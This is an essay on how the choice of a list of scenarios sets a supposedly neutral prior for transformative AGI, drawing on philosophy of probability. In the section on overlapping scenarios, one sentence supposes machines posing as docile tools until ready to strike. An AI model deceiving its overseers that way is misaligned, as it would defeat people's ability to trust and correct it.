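# Choosing a neutral prior for transformative AGI from a list of scenarios

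## What is a neutral prior, and why does it change with the list of scenarios?

People who forecast advanced AI usually state their view as a probability that machines of a certain ability will exist by a certain year. That probability starts from a prior, which is the probability a person holds before considering a given body of evidence. The probability they hold afterwards is the posterior. A forecaster may want a neutral prior, one that favours no outcome, so that any lean in the posterior comes from the evidence. The obvious way to get one is to list the possible futures and give each an equal probability, but there are many ways to list them, and they lead to different priors.

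In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) imagine a food inspector who orders dishes at a restaurant and tests them for Salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the legal precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. An infected dish is therefore twenty times as probable from a careless kitchen as from a careful one. This factor of twenty is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If her prior is one half for each kind of kitchen and her first dish is infected, her odds of a careless kitchen move from 1:1 to 20:1, which makes her posterior 20/21, or about 95%. If her prior for a careless kitchen had been 10%, the same dish would have raised it to about 69%.

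Her probability of one half came from a list of two items. A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and each outcome is a cell. A scenario is a cell that someone has described in words. Metaculus, a website that publishes and scores people's forecasts, builds its multiple-choice questions as partitions, so exactly one option will occur and a forecaster's percentages must add up to 100.

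The inspector also needs a rule for assigning probabilities to the outcomes in a partition. The traditional rule is the principle of indifference, which gives outcomes equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and immediately warned that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions", a warning the philosopher of science John Norton quotes in *Problems for Probability*.

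### Transformative AGI, and the need for a date

Here, transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost or less. The threshold comes from an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Two entrants, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), gave it this name in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* to exclude lesser achievements. Driverless vehicles that put every human driver out of work would not qualify on their own, nor would a superhuman machine that costs too much to run in place of people. They also interpreted the contest's rules as requiring systems that exist and work at scale by the deadline.

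Other writers set the threshold for transformative AI differently. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, reports a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which AI counts as transformative if its impact is on the scale of the industrial revolution. A technology could meet Cotra's threshold while people still did much of the work.

The date matters as much as the threshold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, while the contest's judges ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still agree with the judges that AGI is possible. They call it likely and expect substantially higher probabilities for the years after 2043. Without the date, "likely" and "0.4%" would seem to contradict each other. A deadline also makes it possible to check the answer.

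### Splitting and merging

One person's informal sketch of the next few centuries includes these three scenarios. In "Solving Intelligence", a leading laboratory builds a superintelligent system within about fifty years by applying enormous computing power to today's machine-learning methods. In "Comprehensive AI Systems", computers get better at one field after another over a century or more. Each new job still takes some tuning and human supervision, but the economy ends up growing by 25% a year. In "No takeoff", growth stays near 2% for centuries and AI matters about as much as electricity or oil did.

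If "Solving Intelligence" and "Comprehensive AI Systems" both count as transformative, equal shares over the three scenarios give transformative AGI a prior of 2/3, without specifying a date. Counting "Comprehensive AI Systems" is debatable because people still supervise the machines, and a strict reader who classed it as not transformative would start from 1/3.

Another forecaster considers the difference between one superintelligence and many specialised systems a detail, so she lists only "Takeoff" and "No takeoff", and her prior is 1/2. A colleague keeps those two kinds of takeoff separate. He also cares about why a takeoff might not happen, so he splits "No takeoff" into three cells: governments forbid the technology, it proves too hard to build, or a catastrophe sets civilisation back. Two of his five cells are transformative, so his prior is 2/5. All these forecasters know the same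 things about AI, and their priors differ only because their lists do.

In general, if k of n equal cells are transformative, the prior is k/n. Splitting one non-transformative cell into m narrower ones leaves k alone and adds m − 1 cells to the total, so the prior falls to

k/(n + m − 1).

With k = 2, n = 3 and m = 3, this gives the 2/5 above. Splitting a transformative cell into m pieces instead raises the probability to (k + m − 1)/(n + m − 1). Splitting a cell into narrower cells is called refinement. Partition dependence is the change in an event's probability when someone splits or merges outcomes and nothing else changes.

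A neutral prior gives each scenario on the list equal probability, so the choice of scenarios can set the probability of transformative AGI to any fraction *a*/*b* between 0 and 1. The list only needs *a* scenarios in which transformative AGI arrives and *b* − *a* in which it does not. For example, a list with one scenario in which it arrives and 99 in which it does not gives a prior of 1%.

The problem is much older than AI forecasting. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, finds that all the classic paradoxes of indifference have the same structure. Redescribing the outcomes, typically by merging two or splitting one, and then applying the principle of indifference again gives a probability that contradicts the first. In an example he takes from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and giving each an equal probability makes the probability of France 1/3.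 If Ireland and Great Britain are merged into the British Isles, it becomes 1/2.

Asking only whether transformative AGI will arrive by the deadline doesn't make the prior independent of the list of scenarios. Giving each answer a probability of 1/2 because nobody knows which is right still uses a list, one with two scenarios, and other yes-or-no questions have as good a claim to an even split. Keynes illustrated the problem with a book whose cover nobody has seen, an example that Norton retells. If we have no reason to expect red over not-red, the probability that the book is red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, so the three colours together have a probability of 3/2, which exceeds the maximum of 1. We get the same total if we treat each of the three AI scenarios as a yes-or-no question and give it a probability of 1/2.

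Someone therefore has to choose which question's answers get equal probabilities, and that choice takes knowledge. Norton accepts that equal probabilities are proper only for a person who knows enough to identify the right partition, and who is therefore not completely ignorant. Whether any rule can identify that partition is a separate, large question.

### The cell for everything else

The future may match none of the three scenarios, so they do not form a partition. The usual fix is to add a catch-all cell, "none of the listed scenarios". Wenmackers and Romeijn stress that a catch-all has no content beyond that phrase.

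Adding a catch-all to the running example gives each of the four cells a probability of 1/4. Some of the futures nobody thought of may well contain transformative AGI, so the prior is not simply 2/4. If q is the probability of transformative AGI within the catch-all, the prior is 1/2 + q/4, which can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. Setting q at 1/2 gives 5/8. Setting it at 2/3, on the assumption that unlisted futures resemble listed ones, gives 2/3, the same prior as without the catch-all. The forecaster now has to choose q with nothing to base it on, because the catch-all is defined as the futures nobody thought of.

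De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, reports that philosophers widely agree there is no principled way to give the catch-all a probability, though she disputes the conclusions they draw from this. In everyday forecasting, people tend to make it too small. Steinhardt, in *The “Other” Option*, tried to predict which basketball player would have the highest scoring average over one week of the NBA season. He named five stars and left 23% for everyone else, but neither the winner nor the runner-up was on his list. He concluded that 60–70% would have been right, partly because the league has thirty teams and five names leave out most of their best players. But he thinks "other" can safely be tiny when predicting a weekend's top film at the box office. The right size therefore depends on the subject, whereas an equal share, which is 25% here, depends only on the number of options.

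The sketch of the three AI scenarios assigns unequal credences, which it calls very weak: 10% for "Solving Intelligence", 25% for "Comprehensive AI Systems", perhaps 50% for "No takeoff", and at least 15% for a future that looks nothing like any of them. Transformative AGI therefore gets 35%, plus whatever part of the last 15% belongs to it, for a maximum of 50%. Equal shares over the same four cells would give it at least 50%. The results differ because the sketch's credences are a rough posterior that already includes a good deal of evidence. They come from weighing the long record of steady growth since the industrial revolution against strong independent arguments for early arrival, of which a search found only three.

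With a catch-all, the forecaster also has to choose what to do when somebody thinks of a new scenario, such as people merging with their machines. The forecaster can start again with five equal cells, which lowers every old scenario from 1/4 to 1/5, or take the new scenario's probability from the catch-all alone. Wenmackers and Romeijn recount that the philosopher John Earman described the second option as shaving new theories off the catch-all. It leaves the old scenarios' probabilities unchanged, but Earman was unhappy with it because each later scenario must draw its probability from a smaller remainder.

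### Flat lists and trees

The lists so far have put every scenario on one level. A tree instead sorts the scenarios by a series of questions and divides the probability equally at each fork.

Without the catch-all, the prior for transformative AGI depends on how we divide the three scenarios. A flat list gives each scenario 1/3, so the prior is 2/3. If we first ask whether there is a takeoff, "No takeoff" gets 1/2 and the two transformative scenarios get 1/4 each, so the prior is 1/2. If we first ask whether today's methods plus enough computing power will produce superintelligence, "Solving Intelligence" gets 1/2 and the other two scenarios get 1/4 each, so the prior is 3/4.

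Arranging the scenarios in a tree gives the prior some protection against changes to the list. If the forecaster who first asked about takeoff then splits "No takeoff" into three causes, the prior stays at 1/2, because the causes share the 1/2 already assigned to "No takeoff" and get 1/6 each. The prior then depends entirely on which question the forecaster asks first.

Norton gives a version of this with two coins on display. A flat list of no heads, one head and two heads gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. Treating each coin as a fork gives four outcomes at 1/4 each, so one head has a probability of 1/2. Norton says that the fork, which most people who have met coin problems would choose, is correct for two fair, independent tosses, but the example doesn't say that the coins were tossed. A collector may have laid them out to show both faces, in which case one head is certain.

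The same thing happens with a better-known set of AI scenarios, from *Five Worlds of AI* by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. In one world, AI progress stalls (AI-Fizzle). In two, AI brings about a revolution like the industrial one, for better (Futurama) or worse (AI-Dystopia). In the other two, AI becomes something like an alien civilisation and either looks after humanity (Singularia) or wipes it out (Paperclipalypse). The paper also arranges the worlds in a flowchart that splits first on whether AI fizzles and then, if it doesn't, on whether civilisation recognisably continues. The paper assigns no probabilities. Giving the five worlds equal shares would put AI-Fizzle at 1/5, while splitting evenly at each fork of the flowchart would put it at 1/2.

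The prior also depends on the threshold for calling AI transformative. By Cotra's industrial-revolution standard, every world except AI-Fizzle is transformative, so the prior is 4/5 on the flat list and 1/2 on the tree. If AI must do nearly all valuable work, only Singularia and Paperclipalypse clearly qualify, because in the two middle worlds AI takes over many expert tasks but remains a tool. That lowers the prior to 2/5 on the flat list and 1/4 on the tree.

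### What a long list implies

A longer list might give a more stable prior than a list of three or five, and *60+ Possible Futures* is a good test of this. Its compiler tried to brainstorm as many futures as possible, invited readers to suggest missing ones, and promised to add any that did not substantially overlap with the rest and that the compiler thought had at least a 0.01% chance of happening. The list has 73 entries in eight categories. The table gives each category's probability when all entries get equal shares, and when probability is split equally at each fork in the list's own headings (AGI or none; with AGI, death or survival; then the categories below).

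| Category | Entries | Equal entries | Equal forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI: humanity prevents it | 10 | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| No AGI: extinction by other means | 3 | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| No AGI: a different path | 4 | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| No AGI: other factors | 5 | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| AGI: humanity dies | 8 | 11.0% | 25.0% |
| AGI: survival, life somewhat normal | 23 | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| AGI: survival as very different humans | 11 | 15.1% | 8.3% |
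| AGI: survival, universe optimised | 9 | 12.3% | 8.3% |

Fifty-one of the 73 entries include AGI, so weighting every entry equally gives AGI a probability of 70%. Splitting the probability equally at each fork gives 50%. The chance that AGI arrives and humanity dies out is 11% with equal entries and 25% with equal forks.

The 70% seems to reflect which scenarios are easy to think of, rather than anything about AI itself. Writers can imagine an AGI acting as an oracle, a genie, a zoo-keeper or a philosopher, and each idea becomes an entry, but there is less to write about a world in which nobody manages to build one. The three entries credited to readers fit this pattern, since all of them are on the AGI side. Without them the figure would be 48 out of 70, or 69%. Some neighbouring entries also differ in ways that have no bearing on whether AGI arrives. For example, two entries describe the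 same machine turning people into paperclips and differ only in whether the machine is conscious.

An equal split also seems at odds with the compiler's own standard for including a future, which was a probability of at least 0.01%. Each of the 73 futures gets about 1.4%, some 137 times that threshold, so the one in which aliens melt every computer on Earth gets the same probability as the one in which humanity stagnates.

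### Overlaps, gaps and missing dates

All of this arithmetic takes for granted that the lists are partitions. Real ones seldom are.

Scenarios can overlap, but giving them shares of probability that add up to one treats every hybrid as impossible. Aaronson and Barak took their format from a 1995 paper by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, whose five worlds corresponded to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures. They acknowledge that their own worlds are not mutually exclusive. Humanity might land in a mixture of worlds or move from one to another, and people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Paperclipalypse may look identical to Futurama for a time, if the machines pose as docile tools until they are ready to strike. The scenarios in *60+ Possible Futures* overlap too. "Slow take-off AI" is about the speed of progress and "Human retirement"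 is about who does the work and who gets the goods, so both could easily come true. One commenter on that list took its entries for stereotypes and expected the real future to be a hybrid of several.

Gaps are harder to notice because the missing scenario isn't on the list. The physicist John Preskill asked Aaronson and Barak where the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg was on their list. Aaronson answered that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. His answer turned the gap into an overlap, since the same world could fall under any of the three scenarios.

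Leaving a scenario off the list can badly distort the conclusion. The food inspector orders five dishes, and all five test positive. Her list has only two kitchens, and the results favour the careless one by 20 to the fifth power, or 3.2 million to one, so by that list she should be almost certain. But she starts to suspect that her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would always give five positives, while a careless kitchen would give them on only about one visit in 3,125, so the list supported near-certainty only because it left out the best explanation.

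Missing dates are the most serious problem for a prior for transformative AGI, because the prior is meaningless without a date. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* tells question writers to use absolute dates in place of phrases like "in this century". Scenario writers rarely give such dates, so others have to supply them. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is due to resolve on January 1, 2050. *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, on the prediction-market site Manifold, uses the same five worlds but a date of 2150, with the remark that 2050 seemed plausibly too early for a correct answer. At one point, Metaculus forecasters gave Singularia 18% and AI-Dystopia 26%, while Manifold traders gave them 38% and 9%. The deadline can't explain the whole difference, since the two groups are made up of different people. But the date does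 change what the worlds mean. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines that world as one in which transformative AI is never created, which no one can establish in 2050.

Adding a deadline refines the running example by splitting "Solving Intelligence" and "Comprehensive AI Systems" each into an early version, in which transformative AGI exists by the deadline, and a late version, in which it comes afterwards. With "No takeoff", that makes five cells, two of them early, so the prior is 2/5. The prior is the same whether the deadline is 2043 or 2060, which would mean that transformative AGI has no chance of arriving between those dates. Putting both deadlines on one list avoids this absurd result. Each of the two scenarios then splits into three periods, which makes seven cells with "No takeoff". The prior is 2/7 for 2043 and 4/7 for 2060.

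## Can any rule pick out the right list of scenarios?

Assigning equal probability to each scenario gives a definite prior only once the list is fixed, so defenders of the principle of indifference have looked for a rule for choosing the list. Several of their rules work well for dice and playing cards. Transformative AGI is a harder case, because a useful rule would have to give a single probability that it arrives by a stated date, before the forecaster has studied the evidence.

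### Keynes and indivisible alternatives

Keynes tried to repair the principle of indifference, which he had named, by allowing equal probabilities only between alternatives that cannot be split into further alternatives of the same form. This blocks his own paradox about the man from France or the British Isles, because the British Isles split into Ireland and Great Britain, which are countries like France. But someone still has to decide what counts as "the same form". Great Britain splits in turn into England, Scotland and Wales, and if those count as countries too, the list has five entries and the probability of France drops from 1/3 to 1/5.

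Many quantities can be split endlessly. The colours of Keynes's unseen book form a continuous spectrum, and Norton points out that any band of colours can be divided into narrower bands without limit. Giving equal probability to bands of equal width doesn't help, because width can be measured in either wavelength or frequency. Light with a wavelength of 400 to 500 nanometres has a frequency of 600 to 750 terahertz, while light of 600 to 700 nanometres has a frequency of roughly 430 to 500 terahertz. The two bands are equally wide in wavelength, but the first is more than twice as wide in frequency.

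AI scenarios can also always be divided further. "Solving Intelligence" can be split by which laboratory succeeds, then by year and month. "No takeoff" can be split by cause, and each cause by country. Each part still describes a possible future, so Keynes's restriction rules out assigning equal probabilities to the scenarios on any such list and gives no probability for transformative AGI.

Norton reports a looser version from the statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman, in which one uses scientific judgement to choose a level of detail that makes sense for the problem. This is good practical advice, but a person who can judge which distinctions between AI futures are meaningful already knows a good deal about AI, and the resulting prior will reflect that knowledge.

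### Bertrand's chord and the cube factory

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised the best-known example of a question with several equally natural lists. Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Now pick a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand found three answers:

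- **1/3.** Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circle. The chord is longer than a side only if that end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circumference.
- **1/2.** Pick a radius, pick a point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius.
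- **1/4.** Pick the chord's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a central circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong and that the question was badly posed. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that this leaves exactly two ways to resolve the paradox. The first, which he calls the Distinction strategy, is to separate the question into several problems, each with its own answer. The second, the Well-posing strategy, is to treat it as a single problem and look for something that determines one answer. Shackel argues that the leading attempt at the Distinction strategy, by Louis Marinoff, fails.

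Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, made the same point with a factory that makes cubes. In Smithson's retelling, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, the cubes have sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot. Spreading probability evenly over side-lengths gives 1/2. But these are the same cubes whose faces have an area of at most a quarter of a square foot, and spreading probability evenly over areas gives 1/4. The University of Leeds' *Justified belief and possible worlds* describes such a factory's boxes by volume, and an even spread over volumes would give 1/8.

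Dates and rates of progress are related in much the same way as lengths and areas. Suppose a forecaster knows that transformative AGI will arrive between 10 and 50 years from now, and that the remaining work will proceed at a steady pace. If she spreads her probability evenly over the arrival time, the chance of arrival within 30 years is 1/2. With the same knowledge, she could instead spread it evenly over the pace, which must lie between 2% and 10% of the work per year, and the chance would be 5/6.

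The problem arises for discrete options as well as continuous quantities. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with rows of one, three, five, three and one, on which somebody has chosen a square. A quarter turn swaps the rows and columns, so there is as much reason to give each of the five rows a probability of 1/5 as to give each of the five columns 1/5. But the top and bottom rows are single squares in the middle column, so if every row gets 1/5, the middle column gets at least 2/5. Giving each square 1/13 would avoid the clash, but then neither the rows nor the columns would have equal probabilities.

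### Jaynes's symmetry argument

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question had an answer after all. He proposed that whatever a problem leaves unspecified must not affect the solution. *What makes a probability question well defined part II* illustrates this with a die. Nothing we know distinguishes one face from another, so swapping the faces must leave the probabilities unchanged, which is only possible if each face has a probability of 1/6.

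Bertrand didn't specify the size or position of his circle, so the pattern of chords has to be the same whichever circle we use. If we throw long straws from a distance onto a floor, for example, they should form the same pattern of chords in a circle drawn there as in a smaller circle or one a little to the side. Picking the chord's ends gives a different pattern when the circle shrinks. Picking its midpoint gives the same pattern when the circle shrinks, but not when it moves sideways. Only picking a point along a radius gives the same pattern in both cases, so Jaynes's answer is 1/2.

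Jaynes's method needs enough symmetry to single out one answer, but it breaks down if there is too much. The mathematician Richard von Mises gave a classic example, a glass of wine and water in which we know only that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over that ratio, the probability that the glass holds more water than wine is 2/3. The ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, but if we spread probability evenly over that ratio instead, the probability of more water is 1/3. Norton considers this the strongest kind of paradox for indifference, because swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns one description into the other, so no feature of either can justify preferring it. If we require both ratios to have the same distribution, as Jaynes's approach suggests, the most familiar solution makes more water and more wine equally probable.

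The symmetries start to conflict when we know even less. Norton takes a quantity *x* about which we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. We could also describe it by 1 − *x*, or by 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²), which also run from 0 to 1. Applying either formula twice brings back the original *x*, so the old and new descriptions are interchangeable, and *x* should have the same distribution under both. The first formula turns 0.2 into 0.8, so the probability that *x* is below 0.2 must equal the probability that it is above 0.8. The second turns 0.2 into 0.4, so the same probability must also equal the probability that *x* is above 0.4. Both can hold only if the probability that *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.8 is zero. Repeating the argument from other starting points gives zero probability for the rest of the range too, so no distribution satisfies both symmetries.

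Jaynes acknowledged the difficulty in 1973, when he wrote that the wine-and-water problem might be better regarded as overdetermined, with so much left unspecified that no solution could respect every symmetry. In his final book, published in 2003, he left out this admission and dismissed complete ignorance as too vague to define a mathematical problem. Norton calls this dismissal circular, because the only ground for calling complete ignorance too vague is that Jaynes's methods can't handle it.

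The scenarios for AI don't have the symmetry of a die. Swapping "Solving Intelligence" with "No takeoff" changes what the list describes, so Jaynes's argument gives no reason for equal shares. His argument works somewhat better for timing. He held that someone who knows nothing about a waiting time should assign the same probabilities whatever the unit, which gives every tenfold range an equal share. If transformative AGI must arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from now, this puts the chance of arrival within 10 years at 1/3. If the latest date is 10,000 years away, the chance is 1/4, and with no limits the shares add up to infinity. So the forecaster must choose the earliest and latest possible dates before the method gives a number. Norton also disputes the premise that the unit shouldn't matter. He argues that someone who measures in minutes and someone who measures in seconds know how their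 units are related, so their situations are not perfectly interchangeable.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed a more flexible rule, which chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy that fits whatever constraints we accept. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread:

*H* = −∑ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of cell *i*. Without constraints, *H* is greatest when all *n* cells have a probability of 1/*n*, which is the principle of indifference again. Constraints pull the distribution away from equality no further than they have to. For instance, if all we know about a die is that its rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, maximum entropy gives a six a probability of about 35% and a one about 5%.

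For the three AI scenarios, a forecaster might accept from an outside source that "No takeoff" has a probability of 1/2. Maximum entropy then gives 1/4 to each of the other two, so transformative AGI gets 1/2. But that total follows from the outside source's number, and maximum entropy only splits it equally between the two scenarios.

Without such a constraint the answer depends on the list, as it did before. The usual remedy is to measure entropy relative to a background measure, which is a set of weights *m*ᵢ that says how much each cell counts before any constraints apply:

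*H* = −∑ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

With no constraints, entropy is greatest when every *p*ᵢ equals *m*ᵢ. In the five-cell list, where "No takeoff" has three separate causes, equal weights give transformative AGI a probability of 2/5. If each cause has a weight of 1/9 and the two transformative scenarios have 1/3 each, the probability is 2/3. The forecaster gets back the weights she put in, so she can't use maximum entropy to choose them, only to add constraints to a prior she already has.

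### Carnap's descriptions and structures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of inductive reasoning, distinguished between full descriptions of a small world and its structures. With three coins, a full description gives the face of each coin, while a structure gives only the number of heads. We can give every full description the same probability, or we can give every structure the same probability and divide each structure's share equally among the descriptions that fit it.

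| Heads | Full descriptions | Equal weight for descriptions | Equal weight for structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | HHH | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| 0 | TTT | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The choice determines whether we can learn from experience. Suppose the first two of three coins show heads, which leaves only HHH and HHT. If all descriptions have equal weight, the probability that the third coin shows heads is still 1/2. If the structures have equal weight, HHH is three times as probable as HHT, so the probability of a third head is 3/4. Equal weight on structures gives the same probabilities as Laplace's rule of succession. With only two coins, for example, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3.

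Carnap recommended equal weight for structures but later withdrew his support. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), Michael Huemer lists Charles Sanders Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Keynes among those who endorsed the distribution that makes learning impossible. A forecaster who expects to learn anything about AI's future from its record has a good reason to reject that distribution, but the reason comes from what she wants the prior to do, not from equal shares alone.

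Both methods give a probability of transformative AGI if we divide the economy into fields of work. Suppose there are ten fields, AI either can or cannot do each one at human cost by the deadline, and AGI counts as transformative if it can do all ten. Equal weight for full descriptions gives a probability of 1/1,024, and equal weight for structures gives 1/11. Splitting the same economy into twenty fields lowers these to about one in a million and 1/21. Using Carnap's structures reduces the effect of splitting fields but doesn't remove it, and no number of fields is uniquely correct.

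### Weighting by length of description

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed giving simple possibilities more probability than complicated ones. He represented each possibility as a computer program and gave a program of *L* binary digits a weight of 2^−*L*, so each extra digit halves the weight. This gives a long, fanciful scenario less probability than a short one, rather than giving every scenario an equal share.

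However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose one language encodes "No takeoff" as 0, "Solving Intelligence" as 10 and "Comprehensive AI Systems" as 11. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so transformative AGI has a prior of 1/2. If another language gives "Solving Intelligence" one digit and the others two digits each, the prior is 3/4. Splitting the scenarios into a tree in two different orders gave the same two priors, because a code like this is also a tree. Each digit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and choosing the language means choosing which question comes first.

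Supporters of the method reply that changing the language changes each possibility's weight by at most a constant factor. If a translator between two languages can be written in 100 binary digits, that factor is at most 2 to the power of 100, and enough data will outweigh it. But 2 to the power of 100 is about a million trillion trillion, and a prior for a single event is set before there is any data to outweigh such a factor.

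Three-word codes for scenarios are also very different from Solomonoff's method, which properly requires adding up the weights of all the programs that generate a history of the world in which transformative AGI exists by the deadline. For a given language that sum is a definite number, but no computer can calculate it exactly, so a forecaster can't use it as a starting point.

### Do causes mark out a natural list?

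The rules so far pay little attention to how the possibilities come about. Huemer thinks this is their mistake, and his proposal is probably the most promising way to choose a list. He first defends indifference itself, which he considers close to true by definition. If probability measures how much reason we have to believe something, then two alternatives must be equally probable when we have no reason to prefer one to the other. He then adds a condition, the Explanatory Priority Proviso, which requires us to assign equal probabilities at the most basic level of explanation. Causes are more basic than their effects, for example, and parts are more basic than the whole.

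In one of Huemer's examples, somebody draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, and makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The marble determines the state of the lamp, so we should give each colour 1/3. The lamp then has a probability of 1/3 of being on, rather than the 1/2 we would get by treating on and off as equally likely. Huemer applies the same reasoning to a 100-mile drive that took between one and two hours. The driver's speed explains how long the drive took, so he spreads probability evenly over speeds. By his rule, the forecaster who was undecided between arrival times and rates of progress should choose the rates, which gives 5/6 instead of 1/2.

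Organising a list by what causes transformative AGI to arrive does rule out some bad lists. For example, it gives no reason to count the conscious and unconscious paperclip machines in *60+ Possible Futures* separately.

Huemer's rule doesn't settle the running example, though. Whether today's methods can produce superintelligence helps to explain whether there is a takeoff, so the rule favours asking about methods first, and that tree gave a prior of 3/4. But whether governments ban the technology also helps to explain whether there is a takeoff. If we ask about a ban first, "No takeoff" gets half the probability, and splitting the other half equally among all three scenarios gives transformative AGI a prior of 1/3. The rule can't choose between the two questions, because both concern causes and the answer to one doesn't explain the answer to the other.

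Smithson makes this objection in general terms, arguing that the proviso may tell us which level of explanation to use, but that level can be partitioned in several ways. For example, Huemer gives equal probability to three views about the laws of nature: that they are deterministic, that they are probabilistic, and that they merely summarise what happens and govern nothing. Smithson points out that we could equally well ask first whether laws govern anything, which would give the third view 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

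Choosing a cause doesn't determine what scale to measure it on, either. Suppose that transformative AGI needs somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10³⁶ computing operations, and that 10³⁰ will be available by the deadline. The amount it needs is a cause of whether it arrives in time. An even spread over the number of operations gives a probability of about one in a million, while an even spread over the exponent gives 1/3. Most forecasters would choose the exponent, relying on background knowledge of how widely such requirements can vary. Smithson says he doesn't see how the proviso would apply to the cube factory, which has the same problem.

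Smithson also tries to repair the rule on Huemer's behalf. Giving "three of clubs" and "any other card" equal probabilities is clearly wrong, because the second cell contains 51 possibilities as specific as the first. So Smithson suggests that each cell must contain the same number of the most specific hypotheses at its level. This works for a pack of cards, whose contents we know, but nobody has a complete list of AI futures to count. Applied to laws of nature, it leads to near-certainty that they are probabilistic, simply because there are so many more probabilistic laws, and Smithson thinks the question shouldn't be settled that way.

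The dispute also affects what we can learn from evidence. Huemer argues that a long run of one outcome should make us expect more of it, because such a run is far more likely under a stable tendency than by chance. Smithson replies that a sceptic can add a third hypothesis, in which the tendency held until now and is about to stop. This fits the run as well as a lasting tendency does, so past data can't favour either one, and if they start out equally probable, they stay that way. Likewise, "AI progress continues" and "AI progress continued until today and stops tomorrow" fit the record equally well. Most people would rightly consider the second far less probable, but the principle of indifference doesn't explain why.

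Huemer concedes that we may not know the most basic level. Chemists might once have given equal probability to each arrangement of atoms and later discovered that atoms have parts. He suggests using the most basic level we are aware of and revising the prior when we discover a deeper one. For AI, the prior would then depend on how well the forecaster understands what makes machines intelligent.

### Is the principle itself to blame?

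The difficulties so far don't show that the principle of indifference is false, and the philosopher Roger White argues that the paradoxes don't count against it. He imagines a square with sides of up to two feet. Our evidence may seem to support a side of 0–1 foot exactly as much as one of 1–2 feet, and to support areas of 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 square feet equally. But a side of 0–1 foot is the same as an area of 0–1 square foot, and a side of 1–2 feet is the same as an area of 1–4 square feet. Together, these claims imply that the evidence supports an area of 1–2 square feet exactly as much as an area of 1–4. White finds this absurd, since the wider range includes the narrower one and more.

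White uses neither probabilities nor the principle of indifference in this argument. The absurdity follows from judgements about what the evidence supports, so at least one of those judgements must be mistaken. The principle is only that equally supported outcomes should get equal probabilities, and it can be true even if we are bad at recognising equal support.

Christopher Meacham argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that White's defence fails. One weak point is the assumption that equal support carries over from each link of the chain to the next. If the evidence doesn't bear on lengths and areas, we may have no reason to prefer either of two outcomes even though they aren't equally supported. Even if White is right, he doesn't say which judgement about the square is mistaken. A forecaster who accepts his argument knows that her lists of AI scenarios can't all consist of equally supported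 scenarios, but she still doesn't know which list does.

Richard Pettigrew has defended indifference on the grounds that it limits how wrong we can be. A forecast's inaccuracy can be measured by the sum of its squared errors, so lower scores are better. Equal probabilities over three scenarios score 0.67 whichever one happens. A forecaster who gives one scenario 1/2 and the others 1/4 each scores 0.375 if her favourite happens and 0.875 otherwise. Equal probabilities have the best worst case, so an extremely cautious forecaster should choose them. But the probability she then gives transformative AGI depends on her list. It is 1/2 if one of two scenarios is transformative and 1/3 if one of three is.

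Another problem, which Wayne Myrvold pointed out in *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017), is that the equal shares Pettigrew's argument supports make learning from experience impossible, as they did for Carnap's coins. Pettigrew has since weakened his position. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), he holds that rationality permits such priors but does not require them, and he accepts the resulting scepticism about induction as permissible, though unwelcome. A rule that permits other priors as well as equal shares doesn't give a forecaster one number to start from.

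Norton offers the most radical criticism, but he too accepts the principle of indifference. He regards it as close to a platitude that if we have no reason to prefer one outcome to another, we should believe them equally. He thinks the mistake is to assume that equal belief must mean equal probability. He argues that in complete ignorance, every outcome that might or might not happen gets the same degree of belief, which he labels *I*. So does every combination of such outcomes, unless the combination is certain or impossible.

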